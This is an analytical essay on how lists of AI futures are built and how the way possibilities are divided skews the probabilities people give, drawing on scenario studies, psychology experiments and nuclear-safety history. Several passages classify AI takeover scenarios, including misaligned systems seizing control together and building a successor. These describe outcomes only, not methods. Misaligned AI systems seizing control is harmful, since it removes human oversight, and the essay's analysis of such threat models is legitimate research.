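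- In "Balancing Act", countries turn inward and advanced AI arrives only after about 2062.
- In "Accelerating Change", technology companies and rival blocs develop AI faster than institutions can adapt.
- In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", many modest AI systems become generally capable by working together.
- In "Emergence", a sudden leap before 2042 gives a secretive project outside the West very powerful AI. The team rated this future the least likely and the most consequential.

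The ratings show what worried the respondents, but they are not probabilities. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is to happen at all, so the probability of the pair above could not exceed 0.51. Respondents also rated three arrival times for advanced AI (under 20 years, 20 to 40 years and over 40 years) at 42, 66 and 43. Only one of these can be right, so their probabilities could not total more than 100%, but the ratings add up to 151.

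Another problem is that the clustering groups conditions with similar scores, and two conditions may score alike without being likely to occur together. Kilian and colleagues described the four futures as covering "the universe of plausible futures", but this procedure can't establish that. They did acknowledge that some dimensions overlap or depend on others, which had bothered some participants.

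The list is also out of date. In three of its four futures, advanced AI arrives after 2042. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reported that central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s. An analyst repeating the study today would want to divide "under 20 years" into several conditions.

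#### How two policy teams shortened their lists

The ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations also began as a grid. The team reduced 25 possible dimensions to nine yes-or-no questions, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It then described four kinds of combination that it had dropped:

- A state-backed arms race without automated AI research, because governments would have less reason to race.
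- Neither automated AI research nor a reliable way to align very capable AI, because alignment matters less when AI is weaker.
- Powerful models that anyone can download, without large-scale misuse.
- One developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no international treaty.

Together, these rules would leave 210 combinations. The team grouped them into about ten stories and later revised these with advice from 20 outside experts.

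The team dropped futures in which open models are harmless, though it accepted that they were plausible, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers. A reader who took the list as a guide to what could happen would be misled about open models. The rule about front-runners looks like a plain mistake. The team assumed that no developer could be a year ahead if America's lead over China was small, but a Chinese developer could be. The rule therefore removes futures in which China is clearly ahead and there is no treaty.

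*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes similar pruning. For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the office combined five uncertainties with two extremes each, making 32 combinations. It eliminated the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new edition scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5 each, which allows 15,625 profiles, and the office again wrote five scenarios.

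The Government Office for Science says that its five scenarios are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. They leave out any action by the British government so that officials can test policies against them. Even the lowest capability score means AI that is substantially better than today's, so no scenario covers a future in which progress stops now. It would not make sense to divide 100% probability among the five scenarios, because the real future might resemble several of them or none.

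In both projects, the final number of scenarios reflects how much a busy reader can absorb, so it is not evidence of how many different futures are likely.

### Sorting existing stories by a few variables

An analyst can start with existing stories, rather than with dimensions, and look for the variables that distinguish them. Three variables separate most of the prominent stories about AI takeover: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or grow gradually, whether one AI system or many take control, and why the systems have the wrong goals. Developers may have trained them towards a badly chosen objective (*outer misalignment*), or the systems may have acquired goals other than the one their developers trained them towards (*inner misalignment*).

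Scenarios can be sorted into eight boxes by whether the change is sudden or gradual, whether it involves one AI system or many, and whether the misalignment is inner or outer. In the 2021 survey, the hostile "Superintelligence" scenario is sudden and involves one system, and either kind of misalignment could cause it. The survey's scenario about influence-seeking systems is gradual and involves many systems with inner misalignment. Its scenario about systems with easy-to-measure goals is also gradual and involves many systems, but their misalignment is outer. At least two other well-known stories fall in that box. Listing all three separately would raise the effective number of scenarios without adding much variety.

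Sorting scenarios by their features also reveals combinations that few writers have described, such as a sudden jump in AI capability that leaves many systems in control, all with goals they acquired by accident. Such a combination may be implausible, or writers may have overlooked it, so it is worth trying to write a scenario for it.

The eight boxes can cover every takeover, but they leave out other catastrophes, such as war between humans and deliberate misuse. Judging by the 2021 survey, these may be about half of all AI catastrophes. Some takeovers also start in one box and end in another. In the Centre for Future Generations story, many misaligned systems seize control together, then build a single successor whose goals are a compromise among their own.

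### Single detailed stories

Other authors describe one future in depth. Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like", written in 2021, traces a timeline shaped by growing computing power, new algorithms and institutional incentives. AI 2027, from the AI Futures Project, is a more recent and widely read example.

Writing a scenario as a chronological story requires keeping track of many variables that affect one another. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* sorts events into variables such as AI capabilities, AI incidents and geopolitics, and traces the links between them. For instance, an AI system that becomes better at hacking and manipulation also becomes harder to control. Putting events in order raises questions that a grid does not, such as who would notice a dangerous development and whether they could respond in time. A story also gives critics specific claims to dispute. The Centre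 for Future Generations had assumed that the arms race in its scenario would end in open conflict, but added another ending after outside experts suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff.

Adding details to a story usually makes it less likely. In the think tank's takeover story, bird-sized drones assassinate dozens of leaders within 24 hours in early 2032, and a terrorist group claims responsibility. A 2032 takeover that begins this way cannot be more likely than a 2032 takeover of any kind, because every history that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. If a story contains twenty details, and each has an 80% chance given all the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

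The same details make the story easier to picture, and people often judge a story more likely when they can picture it easily. People commit what psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy* when they rate a detailed description as more probable than a less detailed one that includes it. The opposite mistake is to dismiss the general possibility along with the details. If no drones appear in 2032, the story was wrong, but that is little evidence about whether AI systems will ever take control.

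A single scenario cannot show how many other futures are possible, and a handful shows little more. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) found in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI) that traditional methods produce two to eight scenarios. They recommended *scenario network mapping*, in which about 20 people spend several days producing 30 to 50 scenarios and drawing arrows from causes to effects. A scenario can lead to several others and can be reached from several others.

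The proposal followed a 2009 meeting at which 13 specialists tried to draw up a shared route to human-level AI. They tended to favour routes that matched their own research, and they did not agree on one. A network can include all of their routes, so participants don't have to choose. It is still limited to what the participants think of, but with room for 50 possibilities instead of five, it can include many unlikely ones.

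### Lists made by computer

Computers could list many more possible futures than people can. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that language models generate trees of connected events, which would help people see which actions lead to better futures. This method is untested, and the models might produce many stories that differ little from one another.

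Evidence from economics suggests that a language model's list of AI futures may lack variety. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) recreated the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters with language models, using more than 2,000 invented personas across 50 quarterly rounds. The models were about as accurate as the human forecasters, but their answers were nearly all alike despite the different personas, while the humans disagreed widely. The language models in Kauk's survey were also nearly unanimous about rogue AI. The ECB forecasts were single numbers rather than stories, and other ways of prompting might produce more variety, but someone who asks a model for a hundred AI futures should still check how many separate ideas they contain.

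*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) makes variety a requirement and uses a logic-based planner rather than a language model. An analyst first describes the actors, the actions they can take, and what each action requires and changes. The analyst then enters the starting situation, sets a maximum number of events and chooses the *drivers*, the facts that make two endings count as different. The program returns exactly one story for each different ending it can reach. It rejects stories that contradict themselves, include actions taken for no reason, or change nothing the analyst cares about.

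The team tried the program on wars and shipping routes, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. For wars it used six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They form 15 pairs. Each pair may or may not be at war at the end, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 conceivable endings, but the program could reach very few of them.

| Maximum number of events | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
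|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different endings, wars | 5 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Different endings, Suez Canal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In stories with up to five events, five of the 15 pairs went to war in at least one story. By the start of 2026, three pairs had actually exchanged attacks (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and all three were among the five. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. But random choice is a weak baseline, since some of these conflicts were already well known in 2021 and the team built its model after the wars had begun. Abdelwahed and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration rather than a separate test.

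Within its model, the program finds every ending that is reachable in the permitted number of events, which a workshop can't guarantee. It can still miss real outcomes that take more events than the limit allows or involve something the model leaves out. In January 2024, attacks on ships in the Red Sea delayed parts, and Tesla, Volvo and others halted production at European factories. No Suez story included a halt, because reaching one in the model took more than five events. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail, but the model had no railway.

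The team did not try the program on AI. To do so, an analyst would have to describe what developers, governments and AI systems could do, and the program could not produce a takeover by any method missing from that description. Language models, by contrast, can introduce things no analyst mentioned, such as a railway, but Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that their stories often read smoothly without staying consistent.

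### Scenarios without probabilities

Most organisations that publish AI scenarios don't say how likely each one is. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving probabilities but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each path and the decisions that lead to it. The Government Office for Science said likelihoods were outside the scope of its work. Forecasting sites, by contrast, attach precise probabilities to outcomes that they describe in a line or two. As a result, readers can't tell from the most carefully developed lists whether one scenario is much more likely than the rest.

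Sarma and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of work by asking conditional questions, such as how the expected arrival of AGI would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. (Language models drafted most of their review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They also say good numbers are hard to get because too few forecasts about AGI have come due to measure the forecasters' accuracy, and nobody independent has validated the most influential models. The field also relies on a narrow range of methods and disciplines, so they suggest recruiting historians of technology, cognitive scientists and econometricians to find its blind spots. More data may not produce agreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same evidence often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive and how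 dangerous it will be.

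## How dividing the possibilities changes the probabilities people give

A forecaster with no evidence about which of n AI futures is more likely might start by giving each the same probability, 1/n. Philosophers call this rule the *principle of indifference*. It works for a fair die, but for AI futures the probabilities it gives depend on how the list divides the possibilities. Psychologists have found that people lean towards equal probabilities even when they have evidence, so how a survey divides the possibilities can affect their answers.

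### Equal shares and the choice of list

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, imagine a 20-sided die weighted in an unknown way. A person who divides the outcomes into "20" and "not 20" might start with a 50% chance of rolling a 20, while a person who counts faces would start with 5%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders prefer 5%. A good reason to agree is that any argument for giving the 20 a 50% chance would apply equally to the 19, and twenty faces can't each have a 50% chance.

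They then try the same exercise on "transformative AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list 2 futures in which it exists by 2043 and 20 in which it doesn't. Treating each future as equally likely would give transformative AGI a probability of 2/22, or 9%. But they point out that someone could have listed 20 futures with it and 2 without, which would give 91%.

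Possible futures have no natural units like the faces of a die. Three of the 20 failures involve war or an attack by a foreign power, and two involve pandemics. Merging each group into one case leaves 17 failures. If someone also split each of the two successes by whether America, China or another country got there first, the six resulting successes would make up 26% of the cases (6/23), a change that reflects no new information about AI.

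Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had estimated a 0.4% chance by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. They used the two lists to argue that such a low number is not necessarily more extreme than 20% or 50%, which the lists support. But they also argue that transformative AGI is unlikely because many more paths fail than succeed and nobody should be too confident in any one path. This argument again depends on how the paths are counted. If no path may have more than a 5% probability, two successful paths can total at most 10%, but dividing the same two paths into twenty raises the limit to 100%.

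### Support theory

Most people have some evidence about the futures they are judging. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, s, which is the strength of the evidence that a person finds for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

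P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Suppose "a great war made worse by AI" has support 2 for some forecaster, and "no such war" has support 8. The forecaster gives the war 2/10, or 20%. Now someone asks about "a war over Taiwan, a war that starts with a false alarm, or any other great war made worse by AI". This is the same event, but naming the parts may bring to mind evidence that the short description did not. If support rises to 3, the answer becomes 3/11, or 27%. For two parts that don't overlap, the theory's rule is

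s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Spelling out the ways an event could happen never lowers its support, and judging them one at a time may raise the total further. Spelling out the alternative can lower the event's probability. If the forecaster thinks through several ways of avoiding war and support for "no such war" rises from 8 to 12, the probability of war falls from 2/10, or 20%, to 2/14, or about 14%.

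Under the formula, the probabilities people give to a case and its alternative add up to 100%, but separate judgements of three or more cases can total more. For example, three scenarios might cover every catastrophe and have a support of 1 each. A person asked about one of them lumps the other two together as "some other cause", which might have a support of 1.5 instead of the 2 they have separately. The person then gives that scenario a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the answers for all three total 120%.

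Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the main predictions. The excess was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, and larger when the evidence fitted several possibilities. Evidence about AI often fits several possibilities. For example, a model that is better at hacking makes takeover, war and misuse all look more likely, so a person who considers each one separately may count the same evidence fully towards each.

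The theory is less well supported for two-way judgements. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the two probabilities sometimes total more than 100% and sometimes less, and they extended the theory to allow for both.

### The pull towards equal shares

Rewording a question can change the probability people give, even when the new wording adds no detail about the event. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two cases (Sunday will be hottest or it won't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day. People's answers leaned towards 1/2 with the first wording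 and towards 1/7 with the second. This tendency of judged probabilities to change with the way the possibilities are divided is called *partition dependence*.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggested that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. A simple formula expresses this:

judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × b

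Here b is the probability that the person's evidence alone would suggest, n is the number of cases and w is the weight on equal shares. Take a person with b = 10% and w = 0.3:

- In a two-case list, the answer is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%.
- In a ten-case list, the answer is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 10% = 10%.

The pull raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. Ben, the invented forecaster, thinks that 90% of AI catastrophes would be takeovers. If his w were 0.3, he would give takeovers only 68% in a six-case list and each of the other five cases 6.4% instead of 2%. His effective number of scenarios would rise from 1.6 to 3.1. Ana's answers would hardly change, because her shares are already nearly equal. Partition dependence can therefore make a forecaster with a dominant scenario look more like one with a long tail.

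The habit may be reasonable for someone who knows little. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains it by saying that people combine a few remembered or imagined examples with an initial assumption that all cases are equally likely. In a simple version, a person adds one extra example of each case to the original ones. If the event happened in 1 of 10 original examples, the estimate is 2/12, or 17%, with two cases and 2/20, or 10%, with ten. If it happened in 10 of 100, the estimates are 10.8% and 10%, so the number of cases hardly matters. Nobody can remember an AI takeover, which suggests that the number of cases could strongly affect estimates of its probability.

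### Experiments on wording

Four of Fox and Rottenstreich's early studies were small, with between 42 and 144 participants each, all students. Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated those four in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* with 603 American adults, after reviewers had approved the plan. About half the participants saw every question worded as yes/no, and the rest saw wording that suggested the full list of cases.

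The last column below gives the formula's estimate of w, which is the difference between the two average answers divided by the difference between the two equal shares.

| Event | Average answer, yes/no wording (equal share 50%) | Average answer, full-list wording | Equal share, full list | Estimated w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 31.9% | 26.7% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins the scoring title among seven lacrosse teams | 27.7% | 25.1% | 14% | 0.08 |
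| IBM's share price rises most among 30 large companies | 19.8% | 18.0% | 3% | 0.04 |
| The hottest day of the week is a weekday | 56.8% | 66.9% | 71% | 0.47 |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 applicants | 59.9% | 47.5% | 10% | 0.31 |

On the weekday question, people gave higher probabilities with the full-list wording, which has the higher equal share because five of the seven days are weekdays. This rules out the idea that full-list wording simply makes people give lower numbers.

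In the job question, people knew the number of applicants and also read parts of a recommendation letter that described the applicant as cheerful, bright and hardworking, but somewhat set in her ways. The question's wording still changed the median answer from 70% to 50%. In 2003, it had changed the median from 40% to 23%.

Ding and Feldman called the replication mostly successful. Of the eleven effect sizes they compared with the originals, one was consistent with the 2003 result, seven were in the same direction but smaller, and three were indistinguishable from zero. Their verdict depends partly on choices they made after seeing the data, which they disclosed. They counted a study with three questions as a success because two of the three replicated the effect, but one of those two, the lacrosse question, passed one statistical test and failed another.

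In the replication, the stock question showed no reliable effect, and neither did a related bet. Participants could choose $10 for certain or $50 if IBM's price rose most. Someone who thought the chance was 1/2 would value the bet at $25, and someone who thought it was 1/30 would value it at $1.67. In the 2003 version, 23% took the bet with the yes/no wording and 11% with the full-list wording, compared with 21% and 24% in the replication. Fox and Rottenstreich paid some randomly chosen participants according to their choices, but Ding and Feldman paid everyone a fixed fee, so their participants had less reason to think about the odds.

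The estimates of w are probably too low, because the wording only partly controls which list people have in mind. With the yes/no wording, 34% of participants still gave Sunday a probability within five percentage points of 1/7, compared with 48% with the full-list wording. Many people who saw the yes/no wording had therefore probably counted the days anyway.

### Markets and experts

Ding and Feldman suggested that the way a question divides the possibilities may matter less in financial judgements than in everyday ones, but earlier evidence from markets points the other way. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found partition dependence in prices, where people who spot a mistake can profit from it. The effect was clear in both a two-hour laboratory market and a market on basketball and World Cup football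 that lasted several weeks.

Sonnemann and colleagues also found signs of this bias in existing markets for bets on economic statistics and horse races. The horse-racing data covered 6.3 million starts from 1992 to 2001. According to Caltech, bettors thought long shots more likely to win when fewer horses were running. A smaller field should help a long shot somewhat, but bettors overrated its chances, which suggests bias. Other explanations might account for any one of the four studies, but Sonnemann and colleagues argued that none could explain them all. If the same thing happens on Manifold, a market creator who splits one reason for a good AI outcome into three could raise its total price even though no one has new evidence.

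In two of Fox and Clemen's five studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject they were judging. Expertise in probability gave less protection, since the fifth study found the bias among leading experts in decision analysis, the field that advises people on how to assess such probabilities. Fox and Clemen also argued that three earlier explanations for similar results could not fully account for the bias: that named events come to mind more easily, that people are unsure what each category covers, and that people take the list as a hint about the answers the researcher expects.

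### The near-equal shares in the 2021 AI survey

The 2021 survey may well show this bias. Respondents gave each of the five named scenarios an average probability between 15% and 18%, close to the 16.7% that each of the six cases would get in an equal split, and the typical respondent was quite unsure.

But every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Someone who puts weight w on equal shares can give a scenario at most w/6 + (1 − w), even if fully convinced of it, so w can be no higher than 0.36 for these respondents. Among less extreme respondents, 64% gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The lowest answer the formula allows is w/6, so their w can be no higher than 0.6.

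Even with w at 0.6, the pull towards one sixth could not have hidden a dominant scenario in the group's average. Correcting for it would raise an average of 18% only to 20%, because 18% is already close to an equal share. For an average belief of 50% to be recorded as 18%, w would have to be 0.96, and respondents who put so little weight on their own evidence would all have given nearly the same answers. The flat average therefore reflects real disagreement between respondents much more than a shared pull towards one sixth. The correction matters more for the catch-all, whose recorded average of 25% would correspond to a belief of 37.5% with w at 0.6.

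The bias could have had more influence through the choice of cases. Three of the survey's six cases involved misaligned AI, so equal shares would give misaligned AI 50% in total, the same as the median respondent's answer. That answer is consistent with both a considered belief of 50% and no opinion at all. If the belief is real and w is 0.3, merging the three scenarios into one, for four cases in all, would have lowered the answer to 42.5%, and splitting them into six, for nine in all, would have raised it to 55%. These shifts are modest compared with the disagreement between respondents, but they push everyone in the same direction, so a larger sample would not remove them.

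### Ways to reduce the effect

Letting people answer with a range does not seem to remove the effect. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people who gave a lower and an upper probability still shifted their answers with the number of cases, even though a person who knows nothing could answer "between 0% and 100%" however many cases there are. Asking for frequencies ("in how many of 100 such futures?") might help a little, since Tversky and Koehler found that the totals of judged frequencies exceed 100% by less than those of judged probabilities. It is unclear whether this would work for a future that happens only once.

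#### Using several lists

A survey team can give different lists to randomly chosen halves of its sample. If the answers differ, the list is affecting them, and the size of the difference can be used to estimate w. Everyone in the 2021 survey got the same six cases, so its data can't be checked this way. A new survey could give half the respondents one scenario for misaligned AI and the other half six.

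Averaging the results from two lists may not remove the bias. In Ding and Feldman's job question, the two averages were about 60% and 48%, which suggest a compromise of 54%. But the equal shares, 50% and 10%, would both pull down any belief above 50%. With w at 0.31, the formula gives an underlying belief of 64%, higher than both averages. Analysts who trust the formula should therefore correct the answers instead of averaging them. If they doubt it, they can still report both numbers to show how much the answers depend on the list.

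#### Asking about each scenario separately

Asking about each scenario separately prevents the number of other scenarios from affecting an answer, especially if different people answer each question. However, "will this happen or not?" suggests two cases, so each answer shifts towards 50%. With w at 0.3, Ben would give takeover 78% and each of the other five cases 16.4%, for a total of 160%. Scaling these answers down to total 100% reduces takeover to 49%, which is further from his real 90% than the 68% he gave in the six-case list.

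An analyst can estimate w from the excess over 100% before scaling the answers to remove it. Under the formula, separate answers for n cases should total 1 + w × (n/2 − 1). Ben's answers for six cases total 1.6, so w is 0.3, and correcting each answer with that weight recovers his 90% and 2%. The correction would be less exact for real people, who may have a different w for each question.

#### Calculating from differences

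*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a method based on a model in which the probability people give combines support for a possibility with a pull towards equal shares. In a yes/no question, the pull always contributes w × 50% to the answer, where w is the weight on equal shares, so subtracting one answer from another cancels it out.

For example, suppose a forecaster's real beliefs, based on the evidence, are 60% for takeover, 20% for war and 20% for a pandemic, and w is 0.3. Asked about "takeover or war", the forecaster says 71%, and asked about war alone, 29%. The difference is 42 points, which is 0.7 times the real belief in takeover. The same procedure gives 14 points each for war and the pandemic, and scaling the three differences to add up to 100% recovers 60%, 20% and 20%. Asking about each scenario directly and scaling the answers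 the same way would have given 50%, 25% and 25%.

The method suits quantities such as dates particularly well. Subtracting the probability of AGI by 2035 from its probability by 2040 gives the probability that it arrives between those years, and neither question has to list cases. With scenarios, the phrase "takeover or war" may suggest three cases (takeover, war or neither), in which case the equal-share parts don't cancel completely. In the example, the calculated probability of takeover would then be 55%, which is still closer to 60% than the direct answer is. The paper reports that the method reduced partition dependence in an experiment, but describes its evidence as preliminary.

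## What lists of scenarios have left out

When a survey team deletes a scenario from its list, respondents should move that scenario's probability into the catch-all category. Ana, an invented forecaster, gives war 4% and the catch-all 5%, so on a list without war she should give the catch-all 9%. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people move much less probability than they should. Nuclear engineers have had decades to learn which accidents their lists missed.

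### The car that won't start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three researchers had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw "pruned" trees that lacked three of the named branches. The researchers warned every group that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. Students then estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch caused.

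| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | missing |
| Starting system | 19.5% | missing | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | missing | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | missing |
| Mischief | 5.1% | missing | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
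| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

In the full tree, students gave 39 percentage points to the branches that were missing from the first pruned tree. "All other problems" should have gained all 39, but it gained only about 6, or 16% of the missing points. In the second pruned tree, it gained 28% of the missing points. The rest went to the branches that students could still see, such as the battery.

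The pull towards equal shares can't explain this. With four cases, an equal share is 25%, so that pull could have lowered the figure from 46.8% only as far as 25%, but the students' figure was 14%. Most of them seem not to have thought of the missing causes.

The 46.8% comes from the answers of the students who saw the full tree, not from garage records, so the experiment shows that the groups were inconsistent with each other but not which was closer to the truth. The full tree may also have left out causes, in which case their 7.8% for "all other problems" was too low as well.

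A second study repeated the result and also found, more worryingly, that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. If the same is true of AI, a short list of scenarios could lower people's estimate of the total probability of catastrophe, as well as distort how they divide it among the causes. A long list can have the opposite effect. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who goes through all the ways radioactive waste might escape from a salt bed to explain why each is improbable, but whose audience may leave thinking mainly about how many ways there are.

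Students who saw only a branch's name gave it about the same share as students who saw its causes spelled out, but splitting one branch into two raised its total by about 30%. Someone with limited space for a list of AI scenarios would therefore do better to name another scenario than to describe the existing ones at greater length.

### Experts and the missing branches

The team repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics averaging about 15 years' experience. The thirteen who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" an average of 6.0%, and the sixteen who saw the first pruned tree gave it 21.5%, when it should have reached 44.1%.

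Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability into the catch-all and the students moved only 16%. But the mechanics still left out more than half of it, and the groups were too small to measure the difference precisely. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), found that people who knew more about a subject also adjusted too little, but were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less.

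That study also tested why people neglect the catch-all. One explanation is that the words "all other problems" don't bring a particular fault to mind the way "battery" does. Another is that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one experiment, people who came up with only a few reasons for a failure gave the catch-all a larger share than people who came up with more. Thinking of many reasons was hard, and people took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. Further experiments suggested that people who know little about a subject rely on this feeling of difficulty, while people who know more rely on the examples themselves.

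This complicates the obvious fix, which is to ask respondents to think of missing scenarios before they give any probabilities. It may help experts but backfire with everyone else. On AI, it isn't clear who the experts are, since someone who trains AI models may know very little about how wars start. Asking for two or three missing scenarios is probably safer than asking for ten.

Respondents to the 2021 survey of AI researchers gave the catch-all, "other scenarios", 25% on average, so they did not ignore it. Nobody knows whether 25% was enough, but a new survey could test whether respondents are consistent. Suppose half the respondents got a list without war and misuse, and the other half got the full list and gave those two scenarios 16% each. If the first half were consistent, they would give "other scenarios" 57% instead of 25%. They would give it 38% if they adjusted only as much as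 the mechanics did, and 30% if they adjusted as little as the students.

### The completeness problem in nuclear engineering

Nuclear risk analysts call their version of this difficulty the completeness problem. Their models list *accident sequences*, chains of failures that start with a trigger and end in damage to the reactor core. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody can prove mathematically that such a list is complete.

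Analysts have struggled to list every scenario since the method began. In 1953, General Electric tried to calculate the probability of a disaster at the Hanford weapons reactors, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Bartel, 2016). Within months the company realised that it couldn't get realistic numbers, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure.

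In the mid-1960s a contractor estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The government rejected the estimate and attributed much of the error to *common-cause failures*, in which one cause disables several parts at once.

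If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 uses, independently, both will fail together once in a million uses. But if a careless maintenance crew also disables both pumps once in 10,000 uses, the real rate of joint failure is about 100 times higher. An analyst who lists only the separate failures will underestimate the risk by that much, even with correct arithmetic.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose critics later prompted Kaplan and Garrick to add a category for unlisted scenarios, was a much more serious attempt. More than 50 people spent three years trying to identify every accident sequence that mattered and work out its probability, using two reactors as examples. In 1978, a review panel led by the physicist Hal Lewis praised the method but found that the study had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The study had also considered only reactors running at full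 power.

These were large categories to neglect. Wheatley and colleagues compiled a database of about 900 events at nuclear facilities. Among the several hundred that bore on the safety of a power plant's reactor core, about a quarter happened while the reactor was starting up, powering down or cold. Human actions played a significant part in more than 165. (These are counts of events, and some events are far more dangerous than others.)

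The fire problem became obvious before the study was finished. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to a seal while using a candle to search for air leaks. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Engineers had designed five emergency cooling systems to back each other up but had run their cables close together, so the fire damaged all of them. The final version of the study, published that October, included an estimate for a fire like this one.

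Estimates of a scenario's risk could still differ widely after it was added to the list. According to *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, the NRC later put the risk from the Browns Ferry fire about 100 times higher than the industry did.

John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power whom Slovic and colleagues quote, argued more generally in 1976 that reactors are so complicated that a safety analysis may well contain a serious mistake. He said this possibility makes a tiny calculated probability meaningless. The objection is strongest against very small numbers. If analysts calculate a one-in-a-million chance of an accident, even a slight chance that they overlooked something could matter more than everything they included. The objection is much weaker against an estimate like Ana's 25%.

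### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps in one of its cooling systems had stopped, and the backup pumps didn't work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure opened a relief valve, which stuck open and let cooling water escape while the control panel showed it as closed. The operators, misled by their instruments, turned off pumps they needed.

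Bartel judges that the Reactor Safety Study partly anticipated the Three Mile Island accident. The study had found that small leaks, like the one at Three Mile Island, were a greater danger than people thought. Engineers had worried most about a large pipe breaking and the reactor losing its water all at once. The study had also correctly predicted that the plant could contain the damage from a severe accident. But it had not included a sequence in which operators misread a meter and turned off the pumps. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the study had examined a reactor from a different manufacturer.

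Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel, said in 2015 that no important accident sequence missed by the study had come to light in forty years. This is hard to reconcile with Three Mile Island unless all small leaks count as the same sequence, whatever the operators do about them. Counting that way is reasonable for estimating how often small leaks damage reactors, but poor for preventing the damage. The standard defence against a small leak is to pump in water at high pressure, which doesn't help if the operators turn off the pumps.

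There had also been a warning in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, without serious consequences. Wheatley and colleagues list this as a forerunner of Three Mile Island, and a 1999 flood at the Blayais plant in France as a forerunner of the 2011 Fukushima accident.

### Near misses outside the models

Reactor cores rarely melt, so engineers study *precursors*, events that brought a reactor closer to core damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an event as a precursor if it gave the reactor at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, or if a fault raised the chance by at least that much.

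Wheatley and colleagues, citing the NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (2010), report that plants' own risk models had not captured 30% of the "non-negligible" precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010. This is the nearest thing to a measured rate of omission in this field, but it is a share of near misses, not of accidents or of total risk. Wheatley and colleagues also don't define "captured", so a model may have missed an event because it lacked the whole sequence or because it lacked one unusual fault in a familiar sequence.

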